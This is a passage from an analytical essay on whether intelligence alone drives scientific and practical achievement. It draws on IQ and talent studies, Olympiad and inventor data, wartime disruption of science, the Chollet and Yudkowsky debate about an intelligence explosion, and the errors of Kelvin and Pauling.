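In 1921 the American psychologist Lewis Terman began looking for the brightest schoolchildren in California. He chose about 1,500, nearly all with IQs of at least 135, and he and his successors followed them into old age. In *The Discovery and Encouragement of Exceptional Talent* (1954), Terman reported that by an average age of 40 the 800 or so men had earned 78 PhDs and more than 150 patents. He estimated that for most of the achievements he counted, their total was 10 to 30 times what 800 men picked at random would have reached.

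None of Terman's children won a Nobel Prize, but two boys whom his team tested and rejected did. William Shockley shared the physics prize in 1956 for the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won it in 1968 for his work on elementary particles. People often tell this story to show that IQ has little to do with great science, but Nobel Prizes are too rare for that. Suppose that one child in a million wins a science prize and that Terman's children were 100 times as likely to win as the average child. The expected number of winners among them is

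1,500 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.15.

The group would probably have had no winner even if a high IQ helped enormously. But the story does show that a strict cutoff on a single test excludes some people who will do great work.

Terman's study also allows an unplanned comparison between men and women, because more than 600 of the children were girls, with IQs about as high as the boys'. Most of the girls became homemakers or took jobs such as teaching and secretarial work, at a time when few universities or companies hired women as scientists. The study may also have improved some subjects' prospects, because Terman wrote letters of recommendation for them.

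Terman treated everyone above his cutoff as one group. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971, can show whether differences within such a group matter. Stanley gave 12- and 13-year-olds the mathematics part of the SAT, a university entrance test for 17-year-olds. Bright children all get nearly full marks on tests for their own age, but their scores on this one varied widely. About a quarter of those in the top 1% later earned doctorates, as did more than half of those in the top one in 10,000, compared with about 1% of Americans in general.

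In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) studied 1,586 people from the top 1%, whom they had followed for more than 25 years. Among people with the same highest degree, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This suggests that high scores don't lead to patents only by getting people into good universities. However, the study's organisers also offered these children fast-paced courses, so an early high score could improve a child's surroundings as well as predict what the child would do in them.

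In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) looked for a point beyond which more ability stops helping. They used four studies that followed 48,558 Americans and Britons from youth, and compared how well straight lines and curves described the relationship between ability and education, work, health and social life. If ability stopped helping above an IQ of 120, say, a curve that flattened there should fit better than a straight line. Curves explained only about 0.1% more of the variance on average, and the researchers found no threshold.

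This result is limited evidence about genius for two reasons. Ability explained between 0.2% and 26% of the variance, depending on the outcome, so most of the differences between people's lives had other causes. We should also expect a representative sample of that size to include about 65 people with IQs above 145 and only one or two above 160.

### Top earners in Sweden

A Swedish study, *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), seems to contradict the finding that there is no threshold. It compared 59,000 men's scores on a compulsory test for military service with their later wages. Men with higher wages had higher average scores, but only up to about 600,000 kronor a year, or $57,300, according to Fortune (2023). Beyond that wage, average scores levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115.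 The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

The same researchers found a weaker plateau for prestige. Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability. One of the researchers told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and the social environment people are born into probably play a major role at the top. The data covered only Swedish men. They also covered only cognitive skills, so top earners may have been exceptional in other ways, such as ambition or charm.

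*Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports the opposite pattern, with the relationship between ability and earnings getting steeper near the top. This holds both for the average earnings of people with a given ability and for the average ability of people with given earnings. The plateau may therefore be peculiar to Swedish wages, or to the way Keuschnigg and his colleagues analysed them.

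Ability could keep helping even if the plateau is real. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 men are very able, and that 20% of them get a top job, compared with 5% of the others. The top jobs then go to 20 very able men and 45 others. More than two thirds of the men in top jobs are from outside the very able group, even though being in that group quadruples a man's chances. The average ability of successful people can plateau while the average success of able people keeps rising with their ability.

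Wages are also a poor measure of problem solving. A fund manager may earn ten times as much as a mathematician who proves an important theorem.

### Olympiad contestants from poorer countries

Mathematics allows a more direct test, because the International Mathematical Olympiad gives teenagers from around the world the same six problems, worth 42 points in total. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 contestants from 1981 to 2000 and counted their mathematics doctorates, publications and citations up to 2015.

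Even in this extremely talented group, small differences in score predicted later achievement. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the strongest predictors. Agarwal and Gaule also calculated that a gold medallist is 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, perhaps the highest honour in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department. That ratio is imprecise, because only about nine of the contestants won a Fields Medal, but it is far too large to be due to chance.

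The contestants' countries also mattered. Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than those from rich countries with the same score in the same year. They also published about 29% less and received about 43% fewer citations (34% and 56% if differences between logarithms are treated as percentages). The gap appeared at every level of talent.

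If one point goes with 2.6% more publications, the 34% gap in publications equals about 13 points. The gap in citations is also about 13 points, and the gap in doctorates is about 16. Scores typically varied by 11 points, so coming from a low-income country lowered a young mathematician's later achievement at least as much as a large drop in measured talent.

Two people with the same score may still differ in ability or interests. Some contestants from poorer countries may train hard for the Olympiad to get into a good university, with no wish to become mathematicians. But rich countries probably train their teams better, so an equal score from a poorer country could indicate more talent. Agarwal and Gaule could not determine which of these mattered, or how much of the difference was due to weaker universities and lack of money. They looked for medallists in other academic fields and in visible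 industry jobs, and found no sign that those from poorer countries had gone into these instead of mathematics.

They also estimated how much mathematics the world loses. Low-income countries supplied 11% of the contestants, lower-middle-income countries 23% and upper-middle-income countries 18%. Multiplying each share by its gap in publications gives

0.11 × 0.337 + 0.23 × 0.194 + 0.18 × 0.083 ≈ 0.10,

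so the contestants as a group could have published about 10% more. This leaves out everyone who never reached the contest. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 64% of the gold medallists, and there is no reason to think that they have 64% of the talent.

### Children who grow up near inventors

Surroundings can differ just as much within one country. For *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked patents to tax records and identified 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes.

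Using school records from New York City, Bell and colleagues found that children with high mathematics scores at about age eight were much more likely to become inventors. But differences in these scores explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children in how likely they were to become inventors. Differences in scores at about age 13 explained roughly half. Poorer children had fallen further behind by then, which suggests that surroundings affect both how children use their ability and how much of it they develop.

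A mathematics test for eight-year-olds is a crude measure of inventive talent, so children with equal scores may still have differed in ability. Families that moved provide better evidence. The younger children were when they moved to an area with many inventors, the more likely they were to become inventors. They also tended to work on the same kinds of technology as the inventors around them. Children who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent computer technology, and those who grew up in Minneapolis, which has many makers of medical devices, were especially likely to patent medical devices. Good schools or clever parents could explain why some children invent more, but would not easily explain why they work on the same technology as local inventors.

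Girls were more likely to become inventors in a given field if women in their area invented in that field, but the number of male inventors made no such difference. Bell and colleagues calculated that the gap between men and women would halve if girls met as many female inventors as boys meet male ones. They also estimated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes that all these groups would want to invent equally often. Many patents are also worth very little.

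### Scientists cut off by the First World War

Surroundings can change children's ability, but the First World War changed the surroundings of scientists who had already finished their training. From 1914, it split the scientific world between the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured the disruption using the stamps Harvard librarians put on each journal when it arrived. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to get there before the war and about 500 in 1917.

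Scientists also held far fewer international meetings during the war, with only seven large congresses from 1915 to 1918, compared with 443 between 1900 and 1914. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept their German and Austrian colleagues out of many conferences until 1926.

To separate the loss of knowledge from the other effects of war, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on enemy research to different degrees. Germany led the world in biochemistry, so 32% of American biochemists' citations of leading research before the war were to work from what became enemy countries. For American biologists it was only 6%. Both groups lived in the same country during the same war, so the effect of losing access is roughly

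(change in biochemists' output) − (change in biologists' output).

American biochemists published about 33% less relative to biologists after 1914, according to estimates from data on 8,734 scientists from 1905 to 1930. Physicists in Italy had depended on research from enemy countries more than almost anyone, and their output fell by an estimated 55% relative to scientists who had relied only on leading research from home.

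Access to the very best work mattered most. Losing access to the top 1% of research had an estimated effect at least twice as large as losing access to the top 3%. The scientists who lost access also produced less work worthy of a Nobel nomination.

Scientists who had been more productive than average lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the others. The toy formula R = √(I × E), in which results (R) depend on intelligence (I) and evidence (E), gives a similar pattern. Halving E reduces everyone's results by 29%, so the people with the most results lose the most. Brilliant scientists were therefore no better protected against a shortage of other people's findings, and had more to lose because they had been getting more out of them.

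Iaria and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Scientists went on citing enemy research from before the war as usual, so they were not merely refusing to cite their enemies. Leaving out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, made little difference to the results. The affected scientists also did not die at a higher rate.

Some doubt remains because scientists who had relied on research from allied countries also published less, and the main analysis did not show a clear difference between their loss and that of scientists who had relied on enemy research. If the two losses were really equal, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The affected scientists also had not caught up by 1930, even though the journals were arriving almost on time again by 1927. The missing years may have done lasting damage to their careers, or their fields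 may have changed in some other way.

### Who has to agree

A scientist with every journal can still get nothing done if the solution needs other people's cooperation. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford University, describes a talk in which an engineer at a leading AI company suggested that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replied that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like.

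Fukuyama argues that cities don't build a water system because many people would lose by it. Residents don't want to pay higher charges. Workers at the water authority fear that automation will take their jobs, shopkeepers don't want anyone digging up their street, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at very high prices. Fukuyama accepts that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, but writes that "it will have no way of overcoming them".

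That goes too far, because people have overcome such problems. *Water Supply of Phnom Penh* (Biswas and Tortajada, 2010) describes how the Cambodian capital did it. In 1993 its water authority lost 72% of its water to leaks and theft. A new director, Ek Sonn Chan, put meters on connections, made powerful customers pay and rewarded staff who collected the bills. By 2008 the authority was losing only about 6%. This took a lot of intelligence, much of it social, but it also took 15 years, money from foreign donors and political backing against people who were used to free water. An equally clever outsider with the same plan would have lacked the authority to carry it out.

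Fukuyama's example therefore doesn't show that intelligence is useless against political obstacles. Yudkowsky counts social skill as part of intelligence, so he can treat winning people's consent as a problem that intelligence can solve. Sometimes it is, since a good planner can phase in higher charges or find new jobs for the workers. But a water seller who opposes the pipes understands the plan, and getting past him takes the money to pay him off or the authority to overrule him.

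Authority often goes to people from a very small group. Suppose a king leaves his throne to the most intelligent of his ten sons, and the sons' IQs vary as widely as everyone else's. On average, the heir will have an IQ of about 123. In a country of 100 million people, about six million will be more intelligent than he is, but they can't inherit the throne because they aren't the king's sons. A historian who tested a long line of such kings would find them more intelligent than 94% of their subjects, and might overlook this restriction and conclude that intelligence leads to power.

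Few countries now choose their leaders this way, but weaker versions of it are common. A large bank may hire the best trader it can find among people with the right degree and contacts. That trader has the bank's capital and connections, which a better trader working alone lacks. If we look only at powerful people, we can easily credit their intelligence with what their starting position made possible.

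### Chollet's argument from the highest IQs

François Chollet based part of his case against an intelligence explosion on the lives of very intelligent people. If the brain were the decisive factor, he argued, people with IQs far above the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as writing that there is no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to make an impact than someone with an IQ of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported 124. Chollet asked how many of the roughly 50,000 living people with IQs of 170 or more would ever solve a problem a tenth as important as Watson's.

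*Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless* makes a similar argument. It lists several people with famously high IQs, including the mathematician Terence Tao, and calls their achievements "rather unimpressive". Tao is an odd choice, because he won an Olympiad gold medal at 13 and a Fields Medal at 31.

Feynman and Watson are also weak evidence, for the same reason that ordinary men can fill most top jobs. If IQs follow a bell curve, about 2,000 times as many people have IQs between 120 and 130 as have IQs above 160. Even if someone in the higher group were 100 times as likely to make a great discovery, the lower group would still make over 20 times as many discoveries. We would therefore expect many great scientists to have IQs in the 120s whether or not further intelligence helps.

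Chollet's claim that extra ability stops making a difference also fits badly with the studies of mathematical talent. In those studies, the top one in 10,000 earned doctorates at about twice the rate of the top 1%. These groups would begin at about 156 and 135 on an IQ scale, though neither was selected by IQ. Doctorates are much easier to count than great discoveries, but the Olympiad results show a similar pattern, and the highest scorers' advantage there was greatest for the rarest achievements. Little can be said about an IQ of 170, because too few people score that high for psychologists to calibrate a test.

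IQ only ranks people, so no one can say how much power would be proportional to a given IQ. Chollet would face this problem if he fell back on his more careful claim that exceptional intelligence does not bring "proportionally exceptional" power.

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky mainly objects that humans differ too little for their lives to settle the question. Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000 times as fast, and he could not have had a complex mental ability that everyone else lacked. If such an ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would have all ten, and that person's children would usually not inherit them all. Natural selection therefore has little chance to build a complex ability unless almost everyone already has most of its parts. On this view, people have the same basic mental equipment,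 with slight differences in its size and condition.

The objection has a simple form in probability theory. Let H be the hypothesis that a mind far beyond ours could solve problems that defeat all human beings, and let O be the observation that the people with the highest IQs have not taken over the world. Then

odds of H after O = odds of H before O × P(O | H) / P(O | not H).

Chollet's argument works only if O would be surprising under H. But if the cleverest people are only slightly more intelligent than the rest, O is almost as likely under H as without it. If O has a probability of 0.9 under H and 1 without it, someone who gave H a 50% chance should lower that only to 47%. Yudkowsky makes the same point by noting that the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, and that it would be a mistake to infer from this that no human can reach the Moon.

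Human variation does seem too narrow to show a limit, as the objection says, but for the same reason it can't show that the steady gains Brown and his colleagues found would continue far beyond the human range. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show what a better brain would achieve by itself either, because humans also have cumulative culture.

Chollet's claim about surroundings has better support. The Olympiad contestants, the New York schoolchildren and the wartime biochemists all achieved less than similar people in better circumstances, despite their high ability. But surroundings can limit what everyone achieves and still leave the most able people with a large advantage. At every level of national income, Olympiad contestants with higher scores tended to become more successful mathematicians, and good surroundings helped the most productive scientists more than the rest. Chollet's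 further inference, that a superhuman brain in a human body, living in today's world, would probably do no better than a smart person, therefore doesn't follow.

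## How brilliant people fail when they lack a needed fact

Lord Kelvin and Linus Pauling had great ability, famous laboratories and clever colleagues, yet each confidently published a wrong answer. Kelvin, a physicist at Glasgow who helped found thermodynamics, calculated in 1862 that the Earth was about 98 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Pauling, an American chemist who had already worked out a basic structure of proteins, published a model of DNA in 1953 that had three strands instead of two and put the bases on the outside instead of the inside.

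In both cases the arithmetic was correct, but a needed fact was missing. A fact can be missing because nobody has discovered it, because it hasn't reached the person who needs it, or because that person has heard it and dismissed it.

### Kelvin's cooling Earth

In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), Kelvin, then called William Thomson, treated the planet as a ball of rock that had solidified at one high temperature throughout and then cooled from the surface. Soon after such a ball starts to cool, only a thin outer layer has lost heat, so the temperature rises steeply with depth. As the cooled layer thickens, the rise becomes gentler. Anyone who measures how quickly rock gets warmer with depth in a mine can therefore work out how long the cooling has lasted.

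If heat moves only by conduction, the cooled layer is roughly √(πκt) thick after a time t. Here κ is the diffusivity, which measures how readily changes in temperature spread through rock. The temperature gradient at the surface, G, is the initial temperature T divided by this thickness, which gives

t = T² / (πκG²).

Kelvin took T to be 7,000 °F, κ to be 400 square feet a year and G to be 1 °F for every 50 feet. In metric units these are about 3,900 °C, 37 square metres a year and 0.036 °C per metre. In his own units,

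t = 7,000² / (π × 400 × 0.02²) ≈ 98 million years.

By now the cooled layer would be a little over 100 kilometres thick, and the rock below it would still be about as hot as when it solidified.

Because the formula squares the gradient, halving it quadruples the Earth's calculated age. Measured gradients ranged from 1 °F in 15 feet to 1 °F in 110 feet, and Kelvin admitted that "we are very ignorant" of how rock behaves at high temperatures, so he allowed for an age anywhere from 20 million to 400 million years. England, Molnar and Richter (2007), in American Scientist, report that the best modern values for his three quantities still give only 24 to 96 million years. Kelvin's range covered errors in the numbers but not the possibility that the formula didn't apply to the Earth.

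A separate calculation about the Sun seemed to confirm Kelvin's result. The only plausible source of the Sun's energy known at the time was the gravitational energy released when its matter fell together, and Kelvin calculated that this could last no more than 100 million years. This calculation was also wrong, but for a different reason. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered yet.

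Many geologists set no limit on the Earth's age. One of them, Andrew Ramsay, told Kelvin in 1867 that he himself was incapable of understanding the physicists' reasons for limiting it. Kelvin answered that Ramsay could understand them perfectly "if you give your mind to it". According to England and his colleagues, nobody did so until 1895.

### John Perry's objection

John Perry, a professor of engineering, had once been Kelvin's assistant and revered him. He found the flaw in 1894 and tried to persuade Kelvin privately. When that failed, he wrote to the journal *Nature*. Perry accepted the mathematics but questioned the assumption that heat moves through the deep Earth only by conduction. If the interior can flow, hot material rises and cool material sinks, a process called convection. This keeps the interior well mixed, so heat from the whole planet can maintain a steep temperature gradient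 near the surface.

A rough calculation with Kelvin's own figures shows how much this matters. Suppose that a solid lid 50 kilometres thick covers a perfectly mixed interior. A gradient of 0.036 °C per metre across the lid means that the interior is now at 0.036 × 50,000 = 1,800 °C. The Earth's age is then the time the interior took to cool from 3,900 °C to 1,800 °C. For a planet of radius R and a lid of thickness L, that is about

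t = (RL / 3κ) × ln(3,900 / 1,800) ≈ 2.2 billion years.

England and colleagues report that Perry's model, with a lid of this thickness, allows any age up to two or three billion years. They add that full computer calculations of convection, which nobody could do in 1895, confirm his reasoning. Perry had shown, almost entirely by thinking, that the gradient did not rule out billions of years, although he had not found the age of the Earth.

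Kelvin understood convection very well, and his 1862 paper used it to describe the Earth's molten stage. But he had evidence that the planet as a whole is now more rigid than glass and probably than steel, so he thought it could not flow. Perry replied that something rigid over short periods can still flow over millions of years. His examples were passages in mines, which slowly close up, and cobbler's wax, which Kelvin used in a favourite demonstration. Kelvin would float corks on water, cover them with a layer of the wax and put bullets on top. After a year the corks had risen through the wax and the bullets had sunk to the bottom. He used this to explain the ether, a substance that physicists then believed carried light, but never applied it to the Earth.

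Kelvin's published answer dealt with another of Perry's suggestions, that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock. *On the Age of the Earth* (1895) had offered Perry's mathematical solution for a sphere whose conductivity changes with temperature. In *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin replied that measurements gave no ground for this assumption, on which he thought Perry's case chiefly rested. He was right about the rock, but he did not answer the argument about convection. Perry had perhaps weakened his case by offering several mechanisms at once. *On the Age of the World* (1895) records that Kelvin then reduced his estimate to about 24 million years.

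Hardly anyone else could argue Perry's side effectively. Biologists welcomed his conclusion but admitted they couldn't follow the argument. Geologists took it as proof that their intuition was better than physics. Perry disliked public disputes and soon moved on to other subjects.

### Why radioactivity was not the missing fact

The usual explanation for why Kelvin was wrong about the age of the Earth is that he didn't know about radioactivity. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radioactive decay releases heat. A year later the physicist Ernest Rutherford gave a lecture on the subject and noticed Kelvin in the audience. He tactfully said that Kelvin had limited the age of the Earth provided that nobody discovered a new source of heat, and Kelvin beamed at him. Rutherford often repeated this story, which may be one reason so many scientists still believe the explanation.

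Including radioactivity in Kelvin's model changes his estimate of the Earth's age very little. Radioactivity supplies about half of the heat that now leaves the Earth, but it heats the whole mantle, the rocky layer 2,900 kilometres deep. In Kelvin's model, only heat from the top 100 kilometres or so, about 5% of the mantle, has had time to reach the surface. If the radioactive heat is evenly spread, it adds 5% of a half, or 2.5%, to the heat flow at the surface, which raises Kelvin's estimate from 98 million years to about 103 million. England and colleagues report that a more careful calculation also changes the result very little, and Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, agrees that the main error was to neglect every way of moving heat except conduction.

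Radioactivity did matter in another way, because it let scientists date rocks. Without it, Perry's argument would have left them with a wide range of possible ages for the Earth and no good way to choose among them.

### Pauling's triple helix

DNA consists of long chains. Each unit of a chain contains a sugar, a phosphate group and one of four bases, which carry the genetic information. On 26 November 1952, Pauling began working on how the chains fit together. He and his colleague Robert Corey submitted a paper on 31 December.

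Pauling first worked out the number of chains. X-ray pictures suggested that a DNA fibre is a bundle of parallel cylinders, each with a cross-section of about 303 square ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A pattern repeated every 3.4 ångströms along the fibre. At a density of 1.62 grams per cubic centimetre, one unit of a chain takes up 338 cubic ångströms, so the number of units in each repeat is

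303 × 3.4 / 338 ≈ 3.

Pauling concluded that three chains lay side by side. He recalled in *The Molecular Basis of Biological Specificity* (1974) that this surprised him, because he had expected genes to have two chains. He decided that the fibres were probably artefacts of how chemists had extracted and stretched them.

Pauling assumed in his calculation that the fibres were essentially dry. If water had made up a third of their mass, the same calculation would have given two chains. He later thought that the fibres probably did contain some water and that their density was lower than he had assumed. The day before he started, he had seen electron microscope pictures of RNA, a close relative of DNA, in which the strands were about 15 ångströms wide. By his later reckoning, two chains would be 16 ångströms across and three would be 19, so the measurement favoured two, although the speaker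 who showed the pictures had warned him that it was difficult to make.

Pauling and Corey then put the phosphates in the middle because the bases and sugars had awkward shapes that would not pack closely, according to a summary of their paper, *A Proposed Structure for the Nucleic Acids* (1953). In their model, hydrogen atoms on the phosphates formed weak bonds that held the three chains together. But DNA is an acid, and in a cell its phosphates lose those hydrogen atoms and become negatively charged, so they repel each other. *A Structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid* (1953), in which James Watson and Francis Crick proposed the double helix, objects that it is not clear what would hold Pauling's structure together without the hydrogen.

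Pauling had plenty of warning that his model of DNA was wrong. Hager (1995), in *The Triple Helix*, describes how Corey calculated that the atoms in the core were too close together, and how Pauling bent and squeezed the phosphates until they nearly fitted. Someone asked where the sodium ions would go, since DNA readily forms a sodium salt. Pauling had no good answer and assumed the problem would resolve itself. Watson and Crick later used Pauling's own respected textbook, *General Chemistry*, to confirm that phosphates lose their hydrogen.

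Linus Pauling had good reason to be confident. In 1951 he had published the alpha helix, a spiral structure found in many proteins, although it disagreed with one X-ray measurement. The helix was right, and the discrepancy turned out to come from several helices coiling around each other. But he had worked on proteins on and off for more than a decade and knew the exact shapes of their building blocks, whereas he spent five weeks on DNA and had no precise structure for any of its units.

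### The pictures in London

Pauling's X-ray evidence came mostly from pictures that William Astbury had published in 1938. At King's College London, Rosalind Franklin had since discovered that DNA has two forms and changes from one to the other at a relative humidity of about 75%. According to Klug, in *The Discovery of the DNA Double Helix* (2004), earlier researchers had mostly photographed a mixture of the two without knowing it. Franklin had also weighed fibres at different humidities to measure how much water they absorbed, and by May 1952 she had an excellent picture of the wetter form. In her *Interim Annual Report* (1952), Franklin placed the phosphates near the outside of the molecule, ten months before Pauling put them in the middle.

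None of this had been published, but Pauling might have learned of it. According to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, Franklin's colleague Maurice Wilkins and the head of the laboratory both refused to show Pauling their pictures. The US government also denied him a passport for a meeting in London in May 1952 because of his politics. But Hager notes that Corey saw the pictures that year. Pauling received a passport in July and travelled to England, but never visited King's College.

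Watson and Crick knew much less chemistry than Pauling, and at first they made nearly the same mistake. In November 1951, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The DNA Riddle*, they built a model with three chains and the phosphates inside. When they showed it to the staff at King's College, Franklin's criticisms pointed them towards putting the phosphates outside. They also got most of their other facts from other people.

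| Needed fact | How Watson and Crick got it | What Pauling had |
|---|---|---|
| The phosphates are outside | Franklin criticised their first model | No access to her unpublished report |
| Adenine and thymine occur in equal amounts, as do guanine and cytosine | The biochemist Erwin Chargaff told them in 1952 | Chargaff had told him in 1947 |
| The wetter form is a helix with ten units per turn | Wilkins showed Watson Franklin's picture in early 1953 | Older pictures that mixed the two forms |
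| Where the hydrogen atoms sit on the bases | Jerry Donohue corrected them | Donohue had worked with him for years |

Donohue's correction let them see that adenine bonds naturally with thymine and guanine with cytosine, which explained Chargaff's equal amounts. Crick also read a progress report from King's College and recognised from the symmetry Franklin had measured that the two chains run in opposite directions. Even Pauling's error helped, because Wilkins showed Watson the new picture when Watson came to tell him about it. Pauling's son Peter, who was in Cambridge, had passed on the manuscript containing the error.

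The University of Manchester's *Rosalind Franklin's contribution to the discovery of DNA structure highlighted* (2023) reports that Matthew Cobb and Nathaniel Comfort, who studied Franklin's papers, call her "an equal member of a quartet" that solved the structure of DNA. They reject the story, common in popular accounts, that Watson understood at a glance what she had failed to see for months.

Pauling might not have found the double helix even with the missing facts. He wrote in 1974 that he had known that the amounts of large and small bases were equal but had not drawn the obvious conclusion that they form pairs. He called his chance of finding the structure before Watson and Crick "rather small". After all, he had looked for the alpha helix in 1937 and failed, then found it in a few hours 11 years later, although he saw no reason why he could not have found it the first time.

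### What colleagues could have supplied

Nobody in Kelvin's time knew about nuclear fusion, so no colleague could have told him the Sun's true source of energy. At most, a colleague could have reminded him that his limit held only for known sources. He already recognized this in 1862, when he wrote that a slow chemical source of heat inside the Earth was extremely improbable but not absolutely impossible. He later became more certain, although he could not rule out sources that physicists had yet to discover.

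Franklin's results existed but had not reached Pauling. Scientists had a similar problem when the First World War cut them off from foreign journals, but Pauling's was easier to solve. He might have learned enough from a day at King's College, if the staff had been willing to talk, or from a long conversation with Corey about the pictures Corey had seen.

It is harder to help someone who has already heard the needed fact and dismissed it. Perry told Kelvin that the Earth's interior might flow, and even put it in terms of Kelvin's own wax. Pauling had Chargaff's ratios, Corey's calculations and the question about sodium. Both men lacked a colleague who understood the objection and kept pressing it. Pauling showed his model to a few colleagues on Christmas Day, and their enthusiasm cheered him up. He sent off the paper without asking Corey to check the figures one last time. Watson and Crick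 took their doubts about the paper to chemists at Cambridge the day they read it.

Pauling changed his mind after seeing evidence, though arguments had not persuaded him. In April 1953 he went to Cambridge, looked at the model of the double helix and Franklin's picture, and agreed that Watson and Crick had the answer. A few days later he told a conference that his own structure was probably wrong. Nobody had comparable evidence to show Kelvin that rock flows deep inside the Earth.

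Cases where a fact was undiscovered or unreported directly support the claim that intelligence alone can't solve problems, because the missing information has to come from outside. But when someone dismisses a good objection, the fault is in their thinking, and Yudkowsky could fairly say that a more intelligent mind would have taken the objection seriously. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is a famous example of a missing fact, but it was wrong largely because he dismissed a good objection.

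### Stories picked in hindsight

Historians remember Kelvin's and Pauling's errors because they were spectacular, so the two cases can't show how often brilliant people fail in this way. Pauling also published his alpha helix despite an awkward objection, and it turned out to be right. Suppose scientists publish 100 bold theories despite such objections, and 70 turn out to be right. Anyone who studies only the 30 failures will find an ignored warning in every one, and may conclude that ignoring warnings is foolish.

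Hindsight also makes the right answer look easier to find than it was. Pauling was "astonished" 21 years later that he had started with three chains, but he hadn't been at the time. England and colleagues note that the geologists who opposed Kelvin, though they look wise today, made estimates that were just as wrong as his and often more so.

Whatever historians' reasons for choosing these stories, they show that great intelligence is not enough to prevent confident errors, since a single case can refute a general claim. They can also show where an error came from, because anyone can repeat the calculation with one assumption changed. Letting the interior flow raises Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age from 98 million years to about two billion, and accounting for water in Pauling's fibres reduces the number of chains from three to two.

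Success can also depend on a single fact. Before Pauling published the alpha helix, three eminent scientists at Cambridge, Lawrence Bragg, John Kendrew and Max Perutz, had tried to find the structure and failed. Pauling thought they failed because they wrongly assumed that each turn of the helix had to contain a whole number of units and that a certain group of atoms did not have to be flat. Chemists had recognised since 1932 that this group was flat. Pauling knew this, and this time he found the structure.

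## How brilliant people fail by working on the wrong problem

Kelvin and Pauling gave wrong answers to good questions. Able people can also fail by working on a question that does not matter, that nobody can answer yet, or that is badly posed, even if their work is correct or ingenious. Greater intelligence only helps them reach a useless answer sooner, unless they use some of it to choose the question.

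### The right answer to the wrong problem

Statistics students learn about two kinds of error: seeing an effect that isn't there and missing one that is. Kimball (1957) added a third in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, "the error committed by giving the right answer to the wrong problem". Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought few people in his profession had avoided this error.

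In one of his examples, an engineer brought a statistician a list of 19 particle sizes, from 25.6 down to 0.7. The engineer said his method could not detect anything smaller and asked how to estimate the average size of all the particles. The statistician gave him a paper on samples with the smallest values missing. But the engineer had fixed the 19 sizes himself by choosing when to take measurements as the particles settled in a liquid. Each measurement gave the percentage of particles larger than one of those sizes. The data to analyse were therefore these percentages, which the statistician never asked about, and the list of sizes was not a sample. The two men discovered the mistake only because one of the engineer's results was far outside the range of a table in the paper.

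In another example, a geneticist wanted to compare the mutations that gamma rays and neutrons cause. About 7% of the radiation in his neutron experiment was gamma rays, so he subtracted 7% from the dose, but he did not subtract the mutations those gamma rays had produced. If both kinds of radiation cause one mutation per unit of dose, a dose of 100 units causes 100 mutations. The geneticist would divide these by 93 units and conclude that neutrons are about 8% more harmful. The statistician he consulted analysed the figures without asking how the geneticist had adjusted them.

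Kimball mainly blamed poor communication. Researchers don't want to waste a consultant's time with a full explanation, and consultants don't want to learn about radiation. He thought patient questioning would prevent most of these errors, which means the consultants lacked the researchers' knowledge rather than mathematical ability.

Mathematical ability may add to the temptation to work on the wrong problem. The statistician David Hand argued in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* that many statisticians pursue questions they can handle mathematically instead of working out exactly what a researcher needs to know. Even the wording of a question can change the answer. Suppose one pair of cars does 10 and 50 miles to the gallon, while both cars in another pair do 28. The first pair looks better because it averages 30 miles to the gallon. But if every car drives 100 miles, the first pair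 burns 12 gallons and the second about seven. Both calculations are correct, but an owner who wants to know which pair costs less to run needs the second one.

*On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind* (Mitroff and Featheringham, 1974) defines this error as the probability of solving the wrong problem when one should have solved the right one. If c is the chance of choosing the right problem and s is the chance of then solving it, the chance of a useful answer is c × s. Someone with c = 0.5 and s = 0.8 succeeds 40% of the time. Perfect reasoning about the chosen problem would raise s to 1, but the success rate only to 50%.

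In practice, c is hard to estimate. A statistical test assumes its question is the right one, so its results can't show that the question was wrong. *Dialectical Decision Theory*, an earlier paper, proposed reducing the risk of asking the wrong question through dialectic, in which people argue from opposing views.

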